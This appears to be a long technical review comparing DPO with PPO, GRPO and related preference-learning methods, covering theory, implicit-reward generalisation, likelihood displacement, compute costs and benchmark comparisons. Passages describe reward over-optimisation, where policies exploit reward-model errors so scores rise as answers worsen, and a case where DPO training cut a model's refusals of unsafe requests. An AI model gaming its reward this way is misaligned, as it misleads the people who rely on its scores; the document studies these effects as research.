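The reference model in this example gives each answer a third of the probability, so coverage is as good as it can be. Full coverage is therefore not enough for DPO to find the best policy. However, the example's policy has only one adjustable number, which makes it far simpler than a language model, and the general analysis holds only for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model.

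The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset. A penalty confines the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the best reachable policy, at least near the reference model. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. Gopalan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the model was trained on MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. Exam accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a model follows preferences. Computing the penalty requires the gradient of each answer's log-probability under the reference model, which ordinary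 DPO does not need.

The reward network can have the same problem. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods in all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward network can express the true reward | Reward network cannot |
|---|---|---|
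| **Policy network can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can fall short |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can fall short | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

In some environments in the lower left cell, online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. But in the tied case at the lower right, it can beat both other methods.

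It isn't obvious which cell describes a typical training run. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, which suggests the right-hand column. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder target. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy writes token by token, so at every point it must reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them. A policy is therefore more likely to fall short of its target than a reward model of the same size.

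The team tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). RLHF beat online DPO when it had a perfect reward model and the team froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO won when the team trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model. These results support the direction of the theory's predictions, but they provide little evidence about which network is weaker in practice, because the team chose which one to restrict.

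### Too few pairs

With limited data, DPO can do worse than training a separate reward model, even if the reward model and the policy could both express the right solution. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers described by $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the first token's reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error with $n$ preference pairs shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$. For DPO, no estimator's error can shrink faster than the order of $d/n$, because the ideal policy for the first token also depends on what the reference model tends to write next, which involves all the features. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, these rates are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

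The faster rate holds for an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. A computationally efficient estimator has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, and in that range this guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The proof therefore establishes a gap for an idealised reward learner but leaves open whether a practical one would benefit.

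Shi and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO model did, both on which answer was safer and on which was better overall.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Training a reward model first adds no information about human preferences. The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and the answers that the policy generates for it to score contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policies if the reward network and the policy network can express the same set of rewards, both optimisations run to completion, and the policy network can represent the best policy. This holds regardless of how many pairs there are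 or which answers they cover.

Their experiments nevertheless show a gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same SFT checkpoint, preference pairs and DPO loss throughout. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a separately trained reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate, averaged over three training seeds, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's, whether training used the full dataset or a fraction of it.

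To test whether the extra samples simply make optimisation easier, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online stage, and the win rate hardly changed. They also tested whether reward models are just better at using diverse data, by replacing the varied human preference data with a narrow set of summaries from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online training still improved the DPO policy.

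The explanation they favour has two premises. First, for many tasks a function that judges answers is simpler than a policy that writes good ones. Second, training needs fewer examples to find a simple function, even when the network could represent complicated ones. If both hold, the first stage of RLHF learns a simple reward, and the second only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. On this view, reinforcement learning narrows the search without adding information.

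For summarisation, the first premise has some direct support. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the policy's size. If the explanation is right, the online advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first with two-word summaries, where writing is hardly more complex than judging, and the online stage improved the win rate by only about one point. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, and the online stage gave no improvement. Judging by that measure in effect requires access to the human summary, and a model with that access could simply output the summary.

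Both results fit the explanation, but the two-word result also fits a rival, the coverage theory. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a given set of pairs covers a larger share of them, and the gap would be smaller under that theory too. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage.

### How well implicit rewards judge new answers

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with one learned from an explicit reward, and whether optimising too hard could harm it. Later work tested the first question by using the DPO policy as a judge and comparing its implicit reward with a conventional reward model.

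*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data, using three instruction-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, which is effectively a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward model lost 3% accuracy on average under such shifts, and 7% at most.

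A small loss of accuracy in judging answers can matter more when the judgments become training data. The team ran two further rounds of DPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, labelling the new pairs with either an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit one. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one. The remedy in this case is to train a separate reward model, which loses part of DPO's saving.

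Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer. These representations largely encode meaning, so raising the score of one answer tends to raise the scores of others with the same meaning. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising those of the chosen answer can lower the probability of other tokens that would have expressed the same idea.

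To test this, the team trained models on statements that people can agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing answers, always marked as chosen, and four disagreeing ones, always marked as rejected. Both kinds of reward learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of the paraphrases.

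Realistic data produced a less extreme pattern. These are average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
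| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was ten points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, so it does not always generalise worse. The results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on held-out pairs. Their new datasets were mostly chat and summarisation, so they may have tested a change of wording more than a change of subject.

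Swamy and colleagues had also found explicit reward models more accurate than implicit ones on held-out summaries, and again attributed this to judging being easier than writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues reject that explanation for the accuracy gap. They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a chance that was initially negligible can stay negligible.

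Razin, Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, which are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained with the DPO loss, distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but it could not produce a single valid route. A model trained with DPO can therefore learn to recognise valid answers without learning to produce them. They acknowledge that this leaves room for Swamy's explanation of why RLHF yields better *policies*, because a model that judges answers well but generates them badly is little use as a policy.

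### Chosen answers that lose probability

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability moves to other answers, which does little harm if they have the same meaning as the chosen one, but they can also have the opposite meaning.

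The simplest experiments each used one prompt and one-token answers. In one, the team trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Conflicts between training examples cannot have caused the drop, because there was only one example.

The geometry of token vectors can cause a DPO update to raise the score of a token that means the opposite of the chosen one. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and that token's vector. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the vectors have two coordinates and the first runs from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at $(-2, 1)$, "No" at $(-1,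 1)$ and "Yes" at $(1, 1)$. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is $(1, 0)$. A unit step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but "Yes" also gains because the subtraction cancels what the two negative words have in common and leaves only their difference, which points towards "Yes".

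The same effect can undo safety training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues used direct preference learning to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their analysis traces displacement in longer answers to pairs whose answers are too similar in the model's internal representation. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the internal states along the chosen and rejected answers, the similarity score, CHES, is

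$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals. Others had proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. This also helped, but less than filtering. Filtering doesn't change the loss function, but it requires running the model over the dataset before training and discards preference pairs that cost money to collect.

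Some displacement is expected, however. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain why this is so when the reference model has been fine-tuned on the chosen answers, as is common. Those answers then resemble the reference model's own output. On that output, the average log-ratio between policy and reference is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. If the policy moves at all, the chosen answers should therefore lose probability on average. In their experiments, win rates first rose and later fell as the chosen answers lost probability. Prior fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues also found displacement in base models without it.

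### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In classic RLHF, the policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human raters and training a second one on its labels. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

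Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that it does not. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct losses and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. With a weak KL constraint, the peak often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. A formula from Gao and colleagues' work on classic RLHF fitted the curves well:

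$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is the win rate here and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula alone does not show that the cause is the same, since a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline in direct methods to the under-constrained optimisation problem. As in the example with answer C, many policies fit the pairs equally well, and some of them are bad.

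The results depended on the choice of loss. DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, while the loss of IPO, a variant, is $(m-1)^2$ for a margin $m$, so it is smallest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it. IPO stayed closer to the reference model, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. Larger models also did better, and the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once. A length penalty, meant to stop models from exploiting raters' preference for long answers, changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

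Developers can't use DPO's own training statistics to decide when to stop training. For models of a given size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. To find the checkpoint with the highest win rate, developers need to generate answers from several checkpoints and have them evaluated by a judge from outside the training run, such as GPT-4 in these experiments.

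## Memory, computation and running time, calculated and measured

Whether DPO's limitations are worth accepting depends partly on how much memory and computation it saves. Much of that saving can be calculated from the sizes of the networks before looking at measured running times. The calculation also shows how much each network contributes, which an overall comparison of DPO with PPO does not.

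### Memory

A network in training takes far more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The Adam optimiser stores three more numbers per parameter, at 4 bytes each: a more precise copy of the parameter, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. Training therefore takes 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen network. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB to keep frozen. Other optimisers and number formats change these figures.

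If all the networks have 7 billion parameters, the methods need this much memory, in gigabytes:

| Method | Policy | Value model | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| PPO with a rule as reward | 112 | 112 | – | 14 | 238 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| GRPO with a rule as reward | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |
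| DPO | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |
| DPO with stored reference log-probabilities | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

PPO needs 252 GB of memory, twice as much as DPO. Of the 126 GB that DPO saves, the reward model accounts for only 14 GB and the value model for 112 GB, because PPO has to train the value model. GRPO with a rule-based reward needs no more memory than DPO, even though it keeps the reinforcement learning loop.

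Training the reward model takes 112 GB as well. That happens in an earlier stage, so it doesn't raise the peak.

The saving is smaller when the reward and value models are much smaller than the policy. At InstructGPT's sizes (175 billion parameters for the policy, 6 billion each for the reward and value models), by the same rule, PPO would need 3,258 GB and DPO 3,150 GB, a difference of 3%.

The last row of the table assumes that developers compute the reference log-probabilities before training and then unload the reference model. Storing one number per answer for 64,000 pairs takes about half a megabyte. PPO and GRPO can't compute theirs in advance because the policy generates the answers during training.

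Lambert says this trick cuts peak memory by 50%. By the table's figures, the saving is 14 GB out of 126 GB, or 11%. The trick does halve the memory for the weights, from 28 GB for two copies to 14 GB for one, but gradients and optimiser state take up most of the memory in full fine-tuning.

These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results a network keeps for its backward pass) and the cache that speeds up generation. Both can be large. The cost table in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a measured peak of 88.9 GiB on each of eight H200 GPUs during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. That is about 760 GB in all, six times the calculated 126 GB. Some of the gap is a matter of choice, since an H200 has 141 GB of memory and developers can fill it with larger batches. The calculated totals are best read as minimums. PPO needs at least four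 80 GB GPUs, and DPO needs at least two, with or without stored log-probabilities.

### Operations per token

For a network with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about $4N$. These estimates ignore the extra operations for attention, which grow with the length of the text. The table below also leaves out prompt tokens.

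| Step | PPO | GRPO with a rule | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the answer | 2N | 2N | – |
| Reward model scores it | 2N | – | – |
| Reference model computes log-probabilities | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Value model predicts the reward | 2N | – | – |
| Policy update, forward and backward | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Value model update, forward and backward | 6N | – | – |
| Total per answer token | 20N | 10N | 8N |

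The amount of computation depends on the implementation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) uses a single forward pass of the value model for both its predictions and its update, which would bring PPO down to $18N$. If a PPO run goes over each batch of rollouts several times, each extra pass adds $12N$ for the repeated updates.

PPO does 2.5 times as much arithmetic per token as DPO, but DPO processes two answers for every prompt. For networks with $N$ parameters, a DPO pair therefore takes $16N$ operations per token position, compared with $20N$ for one PPO rollout of the same length. With 7-billion-parameter networks and 500-token answers, that is 56 trillion operations for a DPO pair and 70 trillion for a PPO rollout. GRPO with a rule-based reward and four answers per prompt takes 140 trillion.

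DPO's total also assumes that the answers already exist. If the SFT model has to generate both, that adds $4N$ and brings the total for the pair to $20N$, the same as for the PPO rollout. But the pairs can be reused, so a developer who tries ten settings of $\beta$ generates them only once, whereas PPO needs new rollouts in every run.

Scoring rollouts with the reward model accounts for a tenth of PPO's arithmetic. Training the reward model takes a further $12N$ per pair, since it needs a forward and a backward pass over both answers. If a project has as many preference pairs as rollouts, training the reward model and running PPO together take $32N$ for one pair and one rollout, twice what DPO takes for a pair.

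### Why generation takes longer than its arithmetic suggests

Generation accounts for only $2N$ of PPO's $20N$ operations per token, but it often takes most of the time. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 14 billion operations, which takes the GPU about 0.014 milliseconds. When the GPU generates a single answer, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

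Writing many answers at once helps because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. By these figures, reading and arithmetic would take equally long at about 300 simultaneous answers. But each answer needs its own cache, which takes up memory and also has to be read. In a training pass, all the tokens are already known, so the network processes them in parallel and one reading of the weights can serve thousands of tokens.

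*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect in Microsoft's software for running InstructGPT's three stages. With prompts and answers of 256 tokens each and small reward and value models, generation was about 20% of the computation in the reinforcement learning stage. The count above gives the same share, because PPO needs $10N$ per token excluding the two small networks, and generation is $2N$ of that. Yet generation took most of the time in each round for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

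More recent GRPO runs show the same pattern. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an ordinary GRPO step took 82 seconds. The policy spent 48 seconds generating answers, grading them took 18, and everything else, including the update, took 16. Generation took 59% of the time, about three times its share of the arithmetic in the count for GRPO.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO on 64 H100s took 61 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger model needs eleven times as many operations per token, but its run took only about 50% longer. Both times include judging the answers and moving data, which don't get faster when the policy is smaller. Doubling the number of rollouts had a much larger effect, raising the time for one version of GRPO on the 9-billion-parameter model from 93 to 173 hours. The amount of text a method generates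 can therefore predict its running time better than model size does.

Scoring a finished answer takes less time than generating one, because a network can read the whole answer in parallel. Once a reward model exists, calling it during training therefore adds little running time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the running times of GRPO with and without an extra pass that scores 24 candidates in each iteration. Across nine comparisons, with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, runs with the extra pass took between 5% less time and 17% more. Some were faster because the policy's answers changed in length, so the runs completed different numbers of iterations.

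Software affects these times as much as the algorithm does. Yao and colleagues report that their system generated answers up to 9 times faster than Hugging Face's software and up to 15 times faster than Colossal-AI, another training system. They were testing their own system, but even a much smaller gap would change a comparison between PPO and DPO. A slow PPO run from 2023 may have been slow mainly because its software generated text slowly.

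### The three stages timed separately

DeepSpeed-Chat also provides a timing of each stage of the classic pipeline. All three runs below used a reward model with 350 million parameters.

| Policy | Hardware | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward modelling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 1 A6000 | 48 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 13 billion | 8 A100s (40 GB) | 2.5 hours | 0.25 hours | 10.8 hours |
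| 66 billion | 64 A100s (80 GB) | 82 minutes | 5 minutes | 7.5 hours |

For the 13-billion-parameter policy, training the reward model took 15 minutes out of 13.6 hours, or about 2%, and reinforcement learning took 80%. Skipping only the reward model's training would have cut the total to a little over 13 hours, so nearly all the time that could be saved was in reinforcement learning.

This result depends on the reward model being tiny, with about a thirty-seventh of the policy's parameters. Its share of the total time rose from 1% to 8% as the policy shrank from 66 billion to 1.3 billion parameters. The team didn't time DPO, which came out the same year, so the table shows how long the stages that DPO replaces take, not the net saving. The times exclude collecting the data, choosing settings and evaluating the results.

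The figures for InstructGPT measure computation instead of time. They are in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. For the 175-billion-parameter model, OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two later stages together added 1.8% to that.

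The 60 petaflop/s-days for reinforcement learning, twelve times the figure for supervised fine-tuning, include the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the updates. With reward and value models as small as InstructGPT's, PPO takes about $10N$ operations per token. If each of the 256,000 rollouts had 2,000 tokens including its prompt, roughly GPT-3's context limit, PPO without the pretraining text would have needed only about 10 petaflop/s-days. Most of the 60 therefore seems to have gone into that text.

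OpenAI's totals don't list the reward model, but a similar estimate gives an upper limit on its training compute. If each of the 33,207 prompts had nine ranked answers, and each answer with its prompt had 2,000 tokens, one training pass with a 6-billion-parameter network would take 0.25 petaflop/s-days, about a fortieth of the estimate for the loop.

In 2022, a developer who also pretrained the model used little compute on these stages compared with pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, not counting human labour. Their figure for InstructGPT is 0.31%, well below the 1.8% that follows from OpenAI's numbers. Neither percentage can safely be applied to reasoning models, because their rollouts are far longer. A developer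 who starts from someone else's pretrained model pays only for the later stages, so the choice between PPO and DPO can determine most of what they spend.

### DPO, GRPO and PPO on the same four GPUs

The most useful recent comparison is in *Ultra-DPO* by He, Guo and colleagues (2026), because it lists reward model training separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, using the same four H100 GPUs for every method. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

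| Method | Reward model (GPU-hours) | Policy (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) | Time on four GPUs (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.70 | 18.70 | 4.68 |
| Ultra-DPO | 0 | 27.88 | 27.88 | 6.97 |
| GRPO | 12.54 | 18.06 | 30.60 | 7.65 |
| PPO | 12.54 | 45.57 | 58.11 | 14.53 |

PPO used 3.1 times as many GPU-hours as DPO. Training the reward model accounts for 12.5 of the 39.4 extra GPU-hours, or about a third. The rest comes from PPO's policy stage, which requires generation, scoring and a value model.

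GRPO's policy stage took slightly less time than DPO's whole run, so training the reward model accounts for the entire difference in total time between the two methods. This is the opposite of what one would expect from DeepSpeed-Chat's timings. Part of the explanation is that He and colleagues started the reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as the policy and capped answers at 256 tokens, which kept generation short. DPO took 1.5 times as long as training the reward model. The operation count gives a ratio of 1.33 if both go once through the same pairs, so the reward model took about as long to train as expected for its size.

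GRPO's low figure needs more caution. With four answers per prompt and a reward model to score them, GRPO should need $48N$ operations per token position for each prompt, three times as many as DPO. It also has to generate the answers, which is slow. If the two runs took the same time, GRPO probably went through fewer prompts, since it is unlikely to have used the hardware far more efficiently. The equal times would then reflect how long the team chose to train as much as the time each algorithm needs per prompt.

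Ultra-DPO, the method the paper proposes, makes the sampling loop's compute easier to isolate because it has no separate reward model. It keeps the DPO loss on recorded pairs and adds a term for new answers. The policy generates two of these per prompt during training and scores them with its own implicit reward. This added 9.2 GPU-hours to plain DPO. In this setup, a small amount of sampling therefore took GPU time of the same order as a full-size reward model, which took 12.5 GPU-hours.

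PPO and GRPO used more resources than DPO here but didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.2 preferred the final DPO model to the SFT model 84.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GRPO and 79.8% for PPO. The totals exclude supervised fine-tuning, which all the methods shared, and producing the human preferences, which Anthropic had already published.

### Other comparisons of DPO and GRPO

The gap can be much larger on a different task. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates training times for three-epoch runs with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Supervised fine-tuning took about 11.0 hours and DPO about 32.6 hours, each on one H100. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, which is roughly five to ten times as much as DPO.

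DPO's three-to-one ratio to supervised fine-tuning is close to the 2.7 given by the operation count, which compares processing two answers with a reference model to processing one without. LoRA reduces the computation in the backward pass, so the match is only approximate. GRPO has no such simple ratio because its running time depends on how many answers the policy writes, how long they are and how well the software keeps the GPUs busy. That is probably why GRPO matched DPO's policy stage in one paper and took several times as long in another.

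Some projects keep the reinforcement learning loop but replace the trained reward model with a judge. *Range-GRPO* (2026) compares such a method with UARM, a baseline that uses a trained reward model. UARM took 19.0 hours in total, including 2.6 hours to prepare the reward model. The judge-based method took 16.3 hours, almost the same as UARM's remaining 16.4, so the judge saved little time within the loop.

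UARM also used five GPUs for policy training, one of them only for the reward model, while the alternative used four, with the policy and the judge taking turns on them. Policy training therefore took about 82 GPU-hours for UARM and 65 for the alternative. The 14 GB in the memory table can understate the hardware needed to keep a reward model available, since GPUs come in whole units. However, the two methods differ in more than their source of reward, so the difference of 17 GPU-hours is only a rough estimate of the compute the reward model adds.

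### What the reference model costs in time

DPO still runs two networks, the model being trained and a reference model, and the reference model takes a noticeable share of the time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model. Both runs used four A100s. DPO took 4 hours 20 minutes and SimPO took 3 hours 11 minutes, 27% less.

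The operation count predicts this quite well. Removing the reference model reduces the number of operations per token from $8N$ to $6N$, or by 25%. If the software saves memory by repeating the policy's forward pass during the backward pass, the number falls from $10N$ to $8N$, or by 20%.

The team's own method gives a second check. It adds a small network that compares the policy's internal representations with those of the reference model. This increased training time by 5% when added to DPO, which already runs the reference model, and by 34% when added to SimPO, presumably because SimPO then had to run a reference model too. The same paper has timings for a smaller Gemma model, but they can't be compared because DPO ran on four A100s and SimPO on two H200s.

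Storing the reference log-probabilities in advance saves less time than SimPO, because the reference model still has to process every answer once. For a single pass through the data, this only moves the work earlier. It starts to save time with the second pass, or with a second run on the same pairs, and each of those passes takes as long as a SimPO pass.

### Cost figures that contradict each other

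Published cost tables can contain plain errors. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that reaching a 65% win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data with eight A100s takes 48 GPU-hours for DPO, 67 for PPO and 42 for the paper's own variant of DPO. In the same paragraph, it reports that the variant has about 15% overhead relative to DPO, although 42 is 12.5% less than 48. The variant needs fewer training tokens, but that isn't enough to reconcile the two.

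The carbon figures are also inconsistent. At the stated power use and carbon intensity, 42 GPU-hours produce 8.7 kg of carbon dioxide, which matches the paper. The same formula gives 10.0 kg for DPO and 13.9 kg for PPO, but the paper lists about twice as much, 20.0 kg and 28.0 kg.

A larger problem is that 48 GPU-hours is too little time for the reported training. According to another table in the paper, DPO needed 3.6 billion preference tokens to reach the 65% win rate. At $8N$ operations per token and 7 billion parameters, processing them in 48 GPU-hours would take about 1,170 trillion operations per second on each GPU, but an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion. If "GPU-hours" meant hours on all eight GPUs, the rate would be a plausible 146 trillion per GPU.

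Abas and colleagues also report a median time per update of 1.41 seconds for PPO and 0.88 seconds for their variant, but give no figure for plain DPO. An update may cover a different number of answers in each method. The paper's claim that PPO uses more resources than DPO agrees with the other evidence, but its ratio of 1.4 shouldn't be used as evidence.

### Tuning, evaluation and preference pairs

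Most of these tables list the resources used by one successful run. Developers seldom succeed on the first attempt, and searching for good settings can use far more resources than the run they report.

The search ranges in He and colleagues' paper include six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for DPO, or 24 combinations. For GRPO and PPO they include 15 combinations, plus five learning rates for the reward model. Based on the GPU-hours in the paper's table, trying every combination once would take about 450 GPU-hours for DPO, 330 for GRPO and 750 for PPO. DPO would then take more GPU-hours to tune than GRPO, even though it takes fewer to run, because its search range is wider. This exhaustive search is hypothetical, and a team can stop far earlier. Still, a few extra settings can easily take more than the 12.5 GPU-hours for a reward model, which a team needs to train only once and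 can then use in every run.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* is unusually explicit about what its GPU-hours include. They cover generation and the training of the policy and the value model, as an efficient implementation would perform them. They leave out evaluation, saving checkpoints and time GPUs spend waiting for one another. They also leave out the value model's preliminary training, which is shared by all the PPO runs in a setting. This training took about half a GPU-hour for mathematics and about 50 for agents working in a computer terminal. With tuning, evaluation and diagnostic runs included, the paper's language-model experiments used about 21,000 H100 GPU-hours.

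Evaluation can take longer than DPO training. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, testing one model on all four tasks took 36 to 44 hours on an H100, compared with 32.6 hours for the DPO run. Every method needs such tests, so the more of them a project runs, the smaller the share of its total computing time that DPO saves. DPO may also need extra tests, because its training loss is a poor guide to when to stop.

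None of the timings include producing the preference pairs. He and colleagues used existing human comparisons, and Jiang and colleagues took their pairs from UltraFeedback. A team that makes its own pairs has to pay for the answers and the labels. DPO does not reduce that cost, because training a reward model requires the same pairs.

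## Controlled comparisons of the resulting models

DPO's lower compute use is a real saving only if the resulting model is as good as one trained with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues could not settle that in 2023, partly because they had no working PPO model for dialogue. Several teams have since trained the same starting model with each method on the same preference pairs, although PPO still uses far more computation in these comparisons.

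### DPO and PPO on five datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest of these tests in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, with DPO and with PPO on five datasets. People chose the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data and in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The StackExchange pairs come from votes on question-and-answer sites, and language models supplied the preferences in Nectar and UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena had 20,465 pairs, and the other datasets had 60,908 each. PPO's reward model also had 13 billion parameters. They evaluated the trained models on eleven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

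The last three columns below give PPO's score minus DPO's:

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
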